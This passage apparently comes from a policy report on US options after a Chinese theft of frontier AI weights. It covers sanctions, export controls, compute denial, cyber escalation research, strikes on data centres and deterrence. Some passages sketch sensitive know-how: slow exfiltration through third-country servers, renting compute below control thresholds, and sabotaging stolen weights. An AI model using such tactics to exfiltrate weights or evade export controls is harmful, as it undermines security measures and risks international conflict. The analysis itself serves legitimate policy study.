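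The decline has several other possible explanations. The indictment of May 2014 had embarrassed Beijing at about the time the decline began. Xi was also fighting corruption, including officers' use of the state's hackers for private profit, and bringing the army's hacking units under central control. Some hackers may have become harder to detect, and FireEye itself thought the remaining attacks might be more sophisticated. Others may have changed targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal thought both American pressure and Xi's reforms had probably contributed.

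The lull had ended by November 2018, when Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. By then many of the hackers whom prosecutors charged had links to the Ministry of State Security, so part of the earlier decline may have occurred because the army transferred work to the ministry. The trade war had also begun, which gave Beijing less reason to keep a promise it had made to avoid economic penalties.

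### The tariffs of 2018

The first Trump administration justified its tariffs on China with a formal finding about technology. The Trade Representative investigated under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president retaliate against unfair foreign practices. The investigation's March 2018 report found that China pressured American companies to hand over technology, imposed unfair terms on licences, directed purchases of American technology firms, and supported hacking to steal trade secrets. On July 6 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese goods worth $34 billion a year. By late September American tariffs covered about $250 billion of Chinese goods a year.

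China retaliated on the first day of the tariffs. The Agriculture Department estimated that foreign retaliation cost American farmers more than $27 billion in exports between mid-2018 and the end of 2019, almost all of it because of China. The government paid farmers about $23 billion in compensation. The tariffs also hurt American importers. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research which found that the tariffs made affected firms 82 per cent more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese supplier, and that these firms took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia.

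Economic dependence therefore does not prevent a costly response if the president wants one. But Trump had complained about trade deficits for decades before the investigation, and he expected tariffs to reduce them. The finding on technology gave him the legal authority to impose tariffs he already favoured, so they are weak evidence that he would have accepted the same losses over theft alone.

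The same administration imposed tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of trade but would not freeze the assets of a few hackers. The two governments were negotiating over the tariffs, and new sanctions could have upset the negotiations. Economic dependence can prevent a small measure even when it has failed to prevent a large one, because officials may care less about the measure's direct cost than about the deal it would endanger.

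Chinese retaliation was also less dangerous in 2018 than it later became. In 2017 China bought about $130 billion of American goods and sold the United States about $505 billion, so it soon ran short of American imports to put tariffs on. Chinese state media hinted in 2019 that Beijing might withhold rare earths, but it did not.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which manufacturers use to make the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

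China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to President Biden's restrictions on chips. China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

Washington continued to restrict Chinese companies for most of 2025. In March the Commerce Department added 80 organisations from several countries to the Entity List. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. In September the department issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Koren and Spicher (2026), in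 *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, estimate that the rule covered about 20,000 more companies in China alone.

China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths. They applied to some goods made outside China with Chinese materials and made advanced chips subject to special review. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Koren and Spicher write that the Commerce Department also paused export control actions that affected China.

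### The companies Washington approved for listing but did not list

Koren and Spicher found that from 2018 to 2024 the Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. After October 2025 it added none for more than a year. At the earlier pace, it would have made about ten rounds of additions in that time. A list that stops growing becomes less useful because companies can change their names. Tenco, which tried to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, had changed its name by 2022 and again by 2024, and the department had to amend its listing each time.

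Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report from June 2026 based on anonymous sources, says that a committee of several departments approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. At least 75 Chinese companies in chipmaking and AI had been through the committee. According to the sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

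If the sources are right, this is the clearest evidence for the argument from economic dependence. The committee includes the Defense Department, so officials responsible for security had already judged the risk serious enough and the facts good enough to act. Small harm and weak attribution therefore don't explain why the department then did nothing. Theft was only part of the case against these companies. A State Department official had also accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and using shell companies to obtain American chips.

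In December 2025 the administration also shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon because officials feared the sanctions would endanger the truce, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*. That month Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

### The chip rule of November 2026

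On November 16, 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi, the Commerce Department released its harshest measure against Chinese AI since the truce. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they had been able to rent them in other countries. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a customer.

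The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked data centres that share work. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

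The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. It formally repealed Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on exporting model weights that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Repealing the controls on weights makes little difference to theft, because a thief would not have applied for a licence.

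The Commerce Department said that its export rule for advanced AI chips was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Departments do not usually say this about their own rules. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line. In 2018 it was the Treasury that protected trade talks. So the officials who manage trade do not always want restraint, and their influence depends on which of them the president listens to.

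Beijing did not retaliate at once. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, which it said departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on November 24 Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls, and that new limits on rare earths would destroy the truce. Dependence restrains China too, so officials who assume that every sanction will bring full retaliation overestimate C.

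### The Megaspeed listing

On November 23 the Commerce Department ended its pause and added seven companies to the Entity List. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. The company says its business is lawful.

A scandal seems to have forced the decision to blacklist Megaspeed. In early November the public learned that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. Bessent then complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the blacklist, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence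 over the investigation.

The seven companies also included Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had business ties with Megaspeed, among them a loan in 2024. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the decision. All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, and the department did not list DeepSeek, CXMT or any other company in China that day.

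The listing's practical effect is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that the department had omitted a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. Since Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, he thought the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and officials now presume they will refuse Megaspeed a licence. On that reading, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips and other equipment.

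### The truce and the threats in early December 2026

The truce still holds, but only for a few more weeks.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| American affiliates rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
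| China's ban on mineral sales to the American military | In force |
| American chip rule | In force, with 90 days for existing suppliers to obtain licences |
| Entity List decisions on DeepSeek and CXMT | Reportedly approved, not published |
| Blocking sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened in July 2026, not imposed |

The two governments extended the main terms of their trade truce in early November (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026; DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). Both have since put pressure on the truce. On November 25 Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. The economist Guo Shan thinks Trump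 has less room to keep his promises to Xi since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (quoted in CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

Beijing has also prepared a legal reply to sanctions over theft. On October 26, a week after the State Department sanctioned five Chinese targets in the Ding case, China's commerce ministry proposed rules for punishing foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. The ministry could bar them from investing in China, trading with it or sending staff there. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the ministry could act against a threat to China's interests before any harm occurs. An American company might lose its business in China because Washington had punished a Chinese company for theft.

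In July, Bessent threatened to sanction Moonshot for allegedly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Washington has neither imposed the sanctions nor publicly withdrawn the threat. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by CTV News, warned at the time that Chinese retaliation could wreck both a planned dialogue on AI and the September meeting between Trump and Xi. The meeting went ahead, but in late October the dialogue was still only a plan. The delay in imposing sanctions fits the argument that economic dependence discourages Washington from acting, though no official has publicly said that the meeting was the reason for waiting.

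Washington has acted against DeepSeek at no cost to American exporters. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and government suppliers to keep them out of their systems. The order concerned the security of federal data, not theft, according to an earlier edition of Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

The chip rule has probably hurt Moonshot more than freezing its American assets would. The company reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times cites a source who expects Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, to be delayed until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is now looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train models on their processors.

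### Trade losses and the theft of a model

If a theft did enough harm, sanctions would be worth imposing despite the trade losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions on a Chinese AI company prevent 5 per cent of the harm from a theft, that Washington is 90 per cent sure who did it, and that the sanctions cost 2 units. If the theft does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit is 4.5 units and the sanctions are worthwhile. If there is also an even chance that Beijing ends the truce, at a cost of 60 units, the expected cost rises from 2 to 32 units, and the sanctions are worthwhile only if the theft does more than about 711 units of harm. A decisive loss of 2,000 units would be well above that threshold, with an expected benefit of 90 units.

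Some of the real losses from retaliation are also small relative to the national economy. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of GDP. A long embargo on rare earths would cost much more, because many factories need rare-earth magnets.

Trade and AI are linked, although the calculation treats them as separate. Data centres use gallium in power supplies, germanium in optical fibre and rare-earth magnets in cooling fans, and the machines that make AI chips also need rare earths. If China responded to sanctions with an embargo on these materials, it could delay the new American data centres that would help to rebuild the lead. This would lower d, because the United States would lose some of the advantage that the sanctions were meant to recover. But the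 effect would take time, since existing data centres would keep running and manufacturers hold some stocks.

American businesses also depend on Chinese AI models. CTV News reports that Chinese models account for about 60 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. The United States would disrupt some of those companies if it imposed blocking sanctions on the models' developers, although anyone who had already downloaded a model's weights could keep running it.

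If AI weights were stolen, lobbying might be less of an obstacle to a stronger response than it was after earlier thefts. Nvidia and the manufacturers that need Chinese minerals would still argue for caution, but the victim lobbying against them would be one of the richest companies in the country, rather than a small company like American Superconductor. OpenAI and Anthropic have already lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models.

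A severe response could also jeopardize Washington's planned talks with Beijing on AI safety. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and after their November meeting Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details, so it is hard to judge how much he would lose. The channel might be most useful just after a theft, when Washington would want Beijing to find the stolen copy and keep it from spreading to criminals. Washington would therefore have a reason to keep talking while imposing sanctions, as it did with the chip rule in November.

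### Denying the thief computing power

Most of the usual economic measures would do little about a stolen model. Tariffs would not stop anyone from using it. Freezing American assets would hurt a Chinese developer that sold abroad or needed foreign investors, but an intelligence service that kept the model for its own hackers would have no American assets to freeze.

Denying compute would still work, because the thief needs chips to run the model on a large scale and many more to improve it. If Chinese companies could no longer rent chips abroad, they would have to choose between running the stolen model and training their own.

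The present threshold is much too high to prevent a small operation. A one-terabyte model fits on 16 H100s with some memory to spare, so 750 H100s could run 46 copies. A Chinese company could apparently rent 750 in one data centre without triggering the rule, and perhaps another 750 in a data centre not linked to the first. Forty-six copies would not do enough research to change the balance of power, but a hacking unit could do a lot of damage with them. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because such a unit could use chips already in China.

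Denial would also have to be fast. The November rule gives existing suppliers 90 days to obtain licences, which would use up three months of a lead of perhaps only four to seven months. The Commerce Department can act more quickly by telling a particular supplier that it now needs a licence for a particular customer, without issuing a new general rule.

Washington has already used part of this power, and a thief would lose nothing from a restriction already in force when he stole the model. But it has kept some steps in reserve. Officials decide on licences under the new rule case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could refuse them all. They could publish the listings they have held back since 2025, along with the wider designation that Megaspeed escaped. They could also stop sales of older AI chips to China, and press the Netherlands and Japan to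 stop servicing the chipmaking machines they have sold there.

KJZZ reports that Trump said in November he would accept a complete end to chip sales, but that if America does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". This is the main argument against a permanent ban, and a serious one, because a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. It matters less in the months after a theft, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

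## Fear of escalation and the lack of a useful forcible response

A missile strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers, and it could also fail to stop the thief. Explanations of American restraint often treat the danger of war (q × E in the inequality) and the doubt that force would achieve anything (d) as a single reason. A reliable hotline to Beijing might make a strike safer without making it more useful, and better intelligence about where the thief kept his copies might make it more useful without reducing the danger of war.

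### What officials feared in 2015

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration decided it had to retaliate for the theft of the federal personnel files. Sanger's *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking* reported that officials thought the theft too large to treat as ordinary espionage, but were struggling to find a response that would not set off an escalating cyber conflict. According to his description, quoted in Roll Call's *Obama Resolves to Strike Back Against Chinese Hackers* (2015), the mildest options were diplomatic protests and the expulsion of known Chinese agents, and some officials feared that the stronger ones would make the hacking worse. The Washington Times (2015) quoted a senior official as saying that the administration needed to be "a bit more public about our responses", partly for deterrence.

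Goldsmith's (2015) *The United States’ Feckless Cyber Deterrence Policy* noted that Obama disliked his options and asked for more. One idea was to attack the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Retaliating Against China’s Great Firewall* warned that Beijing might not recognise this as a response to the theft. The State Department had already spent more than $100 million on tools and training to help people get round censorship, so an attack could look like an extension of that effort. China would at least respond with more hacking, and the exchange could escalate significantly.

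No American retaliation for the theft of the personnel files has become public. A secret response is possible, and Sanger warned that a response might not be obvious. America's own spying and its trade with China also discouraged retaliation, so these reports do not show how much fear of escalation mattered by itself.

The escalation that officials described in 2015 was mostly more hacking, a much smaller danger than the nuclear war that usually comes up in discussions of using force against China. It was still a serious concern for the United States, whose power stations, banks and hospitals depend heavily on computer networks.

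### Why hacking has seldom led to war

Researchers have since found little evidence that hacking tends to escalate. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, describes a long-standing American fear that a digital conflict would turn into one with rockets and bombs. He quotes the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who thought researchers were coming to believe that cyberattacks are not unusually likely to cause escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness had argued in 2015 that restraint was the main feature of cyber conflict between states. They thought states held back partly because they were unsure of their own weaknesses, according to The Diplomat's *The US, China and an Abundance of Cyber-Caution*.

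*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan 2019) cites a survey by Valeriano and colleagues of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. When states responded to an intrusion at all, their response was usually within one step of its severity. Borghard and Lonergan name only two cases in which a state used armed force against hackers: the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither Islamic State nor Hamas could retaliate as China could.

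They attribute this record to the limits of hacking as a weapon. An attacker must first get into the right network, which can take months, and the defender may close the gap at any time. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months. The damage is also modest by the standards of war. An attack on Ukraine's power companies in 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. By comparison, Hurricane Sandy left 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the outages. An attack also reveals the tools and access behind it, which the attacker may prefer to keep for spying. A victim who has suffered limited damage has little reason to respond by bombing.

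This is good evidence about ordinary intrusions, but Borghard and Lonergan make an exception for cases where the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, which they expect to be the most dangerous. If that side has no suitable cyberattack ready, it may turn to armed force. A decisive loss of frontier weights could put Washington in this position, and no incident in the survey resembles it.

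### Surveys and war games

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how Americans would want their government to respond to a destructive cyberattack. As they explain in Good Authority, they recruited almost 1,100 people through an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers varied both the damage and the method, which was hacking, an air strike or a nuclear weapon. When the attack killed thousands, the share who supported air strikes in reply depended on the method:

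| Method of attack | Support for air strikes in reply |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 42 per cent |
| Conventional attack | 55 per cent |
| Nuclear attack | 62 per cent |

The use of hackers reduced support for air strikes by 13 percentage points even when the number of deaths was the same. *Responding to Uncertainty* attributes the same general finding to a 2019 article by Kreps and Schneider. They suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, or may find one less frightening because they see no bombs.

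Theft of weights would kill nobody on the day it happened, so public demand for force would probably be weaker still. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans favour replying to a cyberattack in kind, but support escalation as deaths and economic damage mount. SolarWinds, a Russian spying operation, was closer to a theft. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll in which half of women supported sanctions, 27 per cent a cyberattack and 13 per cent a physical response. Fewer than half of Americans had seen much news about the hack. A theft that officials called decisive would get far more attention, and those officials would have some control over how alarming it sounded.

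Surveys and games that ask people to act as governments give more mixed results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 participants chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. Their choice seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players that tested how hacking might affect a nuclear crisis. Some teams learned that hackers might be able to disrupt their own nuclear command systems, and some learned that they had a way into the enemy's. Teams that trusted their access to the enemy's systems were more willing to attack its nuclear forces. This overconfidence was a greater danger than players' fear about their own systems, which did not give them an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. An American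 government that was sure it could secretly disable Chinese systems might therefore be more dangerous than one that doubted it.

Other researchers think the calm record could be misleading. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking may release tension in quiet times but invite war during an acute crisis. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine a crisis between the United States and China because any special danger from hacking should be easiest to see there. Such a crisis might begin over Taiwan, for example, and could become a war for reasons unrelated to hacking.

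The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has seen how cyber operations would affect a crisis between nuclear powers of similar strength. It defines a militarised crisis as one with a strategic stake, a higher chance of war and time pressure. A theft of weights that Washington judged decisive would involve a strategic stake and time pressure from the start, and a forcible response would make it a militarised crisis by raising the chance of war.

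### Restraint that invites more theft

Goldsmith called Obama's policy feckless because a government that cannot decide how to respond gives hackers little reason to stop. He and Williams later made the same complaint about indictments that lead to no punishment. If they are right, restraint also risks escalation, because each unpunished theft encourages a larger one. Healey and Jervis describe a similar pessimistic view, in which cyber aggression has ratcheted up for two decades.

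The Defense Department moved towards this view in 2018, when its Cyber Strategy adopted "defending forward", or disrupting hackers in their own networks before they can do harm. In the first reported operation, around the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command temporarily took offline the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political messages on social media. Borghard and Lonergan regard this as limited evidence that Washington can act more aggressively without starting a spiral of escalation. The operation was brief and targeted a company in Russia, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to the destruction of an AI project.

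The department kept the phrase in its 2023 strategy, and American teams have gone to allied countries, at their invitation, to look for hostile hackers in their networks. But no American operation inside China over technology theft has become public, and at least one important Chinese group, the contractors behind the domains that the Justice Department seized in August 2026, worked for years without visible interference. Lee writes that the group operated from May 2018 until June 2026. It started a few months before the Pentagon published its new strategy, and in September 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. American agencies may have secretly disrupted the group before the seizure, but the public response was another legal measure.

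It is hard to say whether American restraint caused the theft to continue. Chinese agencies and companies want American technology regardless of how the United States responds, and defences were often poor. The record since 2018 suggests that announcing a more aggressive policy was not enough to stop the theft.

### What a forcible response could achieve

After a theft of AI weights, the United States might want to recover them, stop the thief from using them, punish the thief, or deter future thefts. Force is poorly suited to most of these aims, for different reasons.

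To undo the theft of a model's weights, Washington would have to destroy every copy the thief had made, including any on a hard drive in a safe. Wasil, Smith and colleagues warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that once someone has stolen the weights of a powerful model, the government may be much less able to respond. It could do more in the short period before the transfer finishes. A careful thief might need more than a week to copy the file without attracting attention, and might store it on a server in a third country first. If investigators noticed in time, they could cut the connection or ask the host country to seize the server, neither of which requires force.

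Denying the thief the use of the model is more realistic. A project that used the model for AI research would need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, probably in buildings that satellites could see. A strike on those buildings could delay the research by months. But China has many data centres and could restart the work elsewhere from a backup. To prevent that, Washington would have to hit many sites at once, and Beijing could easily mistake such an attack for the start of a general war. So a larger strike would raise both d and q.

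If hackers were using the model, American intelligence would have to find a few racks of computers in an ordinary building, and another copy could still be running elsewhere. Strikes would therefore work best against large-scale research, although hacking is the more dangerous use of models like those of late 2026.

Nuclear powers can strike each other's territory without starting a nuclear war, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025. But the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) thinks conventional and nuclear forces are becoming harder to keep apart, because military operations increasingly combine land, sea and air forces with operations in space and on computer networks. An American attack on a Chinese data centre's power supply or communications might also affect systems that China's nuclear forces use. Chinese commanders would have little time to work out whether the effect on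 those systems was deliberate.

Covert sabotage would be safer than a strike. American hackers could delete the weights, interrupt the power or cooling, or spoil the thief's attempts to train the model further. But they would face the limits that Borghard and Lonergan describe, some of which make a cyber operation unlikely either to start a war or to solve the problem. The hackers would need access to the right machines, and gathering the intelligence for an operation can take perhaps a hundred times as much effort as carrying it out. If they started only after the theft, much of a four-month head start could be gone before they were ready.

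Secretly damaging the stolen file would also be difficult. When a thief receives the file, he can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check later copies against it. The Farewell deception avoided this problem because the goods were already faulty when the KGB got them. An AI company could leave flawed weights where an intruder would find them. The thief might notice if his copy gave worse answers than the public version of the model, but he could not make that comparison with an unreleased model.

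Cutting off chips would be slower than a successful strike but carries almost no risk of war.

Punishment would be useful only if it deterred future theft. Washington could hurt a Chinese company or agency with sanctions and export controls instead, so force would have to deter future thieves much more than those measures would to justify the extra danger.

Deterring repeated theft could be very valuable, but a threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. Kreps and Schneider argue that a threat of nuclear retaliation for hacking would lack credibility because Americans would find it excessive. A threat to bomb China over a copied file would be hard to believe for a similar reason. Threats of secret sabotage have a different problem, according to a War on the Rocks account of war games on cyber deterrence. A government can test a missile in public to show that it works,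 but if it demonstrates a hacking tool, the other side can fix the flaw the tool exploits.

The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has tried any of these responses to stolen weights.

| Aim | Response | Share of harm prevented (d) | Chance of war (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the file | Stop the transfer before it finishes | High, but seldom possible | Very low |
| Recover the file | Delete all copies later | Near zero | Low if done by hacking, high if done by force |
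| Deny its use | Strike large data centres | Moderate for research, low for hacking | High |
| Deny its use | Sabotage software, power or cooling | Low to moderate, and temporary | Low to moderate |
| Deny its use | Cut off chips | Moderate for research, low for hacking | Very low |
| Punish | Strike the people or unit responsible | Near zero for this theft | High |
| Deter the next theft | Threaten sanctions in advance | Uncertain, perhaps moderate | Very low |
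| Deter the next theft | Threaten armed force in advance | Uncertain, because the threat is hard to believe | Low until Washington has to carry it out |

A worked example shows how the two restraints combine. Suppose the theft does 2,000 units of harm, Washington is certain who did it, and a strike would do the United States 20 units of harm even without a war. The table shows the highest chance of war at which the strike would still be worth making, using the earlier figure of 5,000 units for the harm from a war and a much higher figure for a nuclear war.

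| Share of harm prevented | War costs 5,000 units | War costs 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 11.6 per cent | 0.58 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 0.18 per cent |
| 1 per cent | None | None |

The strike in the bottom row is not worthwhile even with no risk of war, because it prevents only 20 units of harm and causes as much. In the other rows a safe strike would be worthwhile, so fear of escalation is the main reason not to strike. At the higher estimate of the harm from war, officials would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of avoiding war to justify a strike, and nobody can predict a rival government's behaviour that precisely.

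### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

One well-known proposal would make sabotage a normal part of AI competition. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that if one country came close to building an AI far more capable than people, its rivals would disable the project before it let that country dominate them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

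The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference. If that failed, they could openly attack the project's computers, power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this threat already existed, because large data centres are hard to protect. They hoped that if governments understood it, none would rush for dominance.

In a commentary that year, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under the AI version, it would have to attack first, on incomplete evidence about a rival's progress, and the attack might not stop the project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research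 Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, was more sympathetic to the aim but wanted earlier and clearer thresholds, because governments that waited until an AI system was rapidly improving itself might notice too late.

The proposal hardly covers theft, because it applies when a country tries to get far ahead, and a country that steals the leader's model is catching up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss securing weights mainly as a way to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue groups. Beijing could even use their reasoning to defend a theft, since copying an American model would be a less violent way to prevent American dominance than bombing the data centre that trained it.

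Their reasoning would support American sabotage only if the stolen model put China on course to overtake the United States. That is hard to imagine while the United States has so much more AI computing power, unless the model could do most AI research and China used it far more effectively than the United States did. Mutual sabotage would also be bad for Washington. American data centres depend on power lines, transformers and cooling too, and the United States has more of them to lose once both sides accept such attacks.

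### The missing red line

Washington does not appear to have publicly declared the theft of frontier weights a red line, an act it has promised to answer severely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that Washington had not said how it would respond to such a theft. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against rivals who benefit from American work without paying for it. These documents show that officials consider the technology important, but neither they nor the White House's April 2026 memorandum on distillation specify how the United States would respond if China stole a model.

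Gekker and colleagues want the government to fill this gap. They asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rate possible projects in AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage had the highest average score for importance, at 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence with AI companies, at 46.75.

The scoring method also makes the deterrence strategy's first place sensitive to a single rating. The workshop's fourteen attendees rated projects from 1 to 5 and could leave some blank. The researchers converted a 5 into 100 points, a 4 into 10 and a 3 into 1. The published average is possible only if nine people rated the deterrence strategy and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the average would have fallen by ten points and the strategy would have dropped out of the top five. The ranking shows that several well-placed experts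 thought deterrence very important, but not that the field agrees it should come first.

Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of responses. They do not propose a military strike, and they warn that responses should be proportionate enough to avoid spiraling escalation. They recommend a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, and a short public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response. At present, they argue, Washington could suffer the harms of escalation after a theft without having had the benefit of deterrence. They expect the policy to deter some thefts, but not all, by making the consequences seem too severe.

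A public red line would also have risks. Gekker and colleagues note that officially naming AI models as strategic targets might advertise their value and their weakness. A red line around weights could also make distillation or the theft of training methods look safer. And if Washington promised a severe response and then did nothing, because it was unsure of the culprit or wanted to save a trade deal, its next threat would be less believable.

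Wasil and colleagues suggest the less public step of making formal plans for particular AI emergencies, with "red-lines" or "triggers" that would put each plan into effect, and testing the plans in regular drills. Such plans could help officials act within the few months when a response might still reduce the harm. But triggers known only to American officials could not deter a thief.
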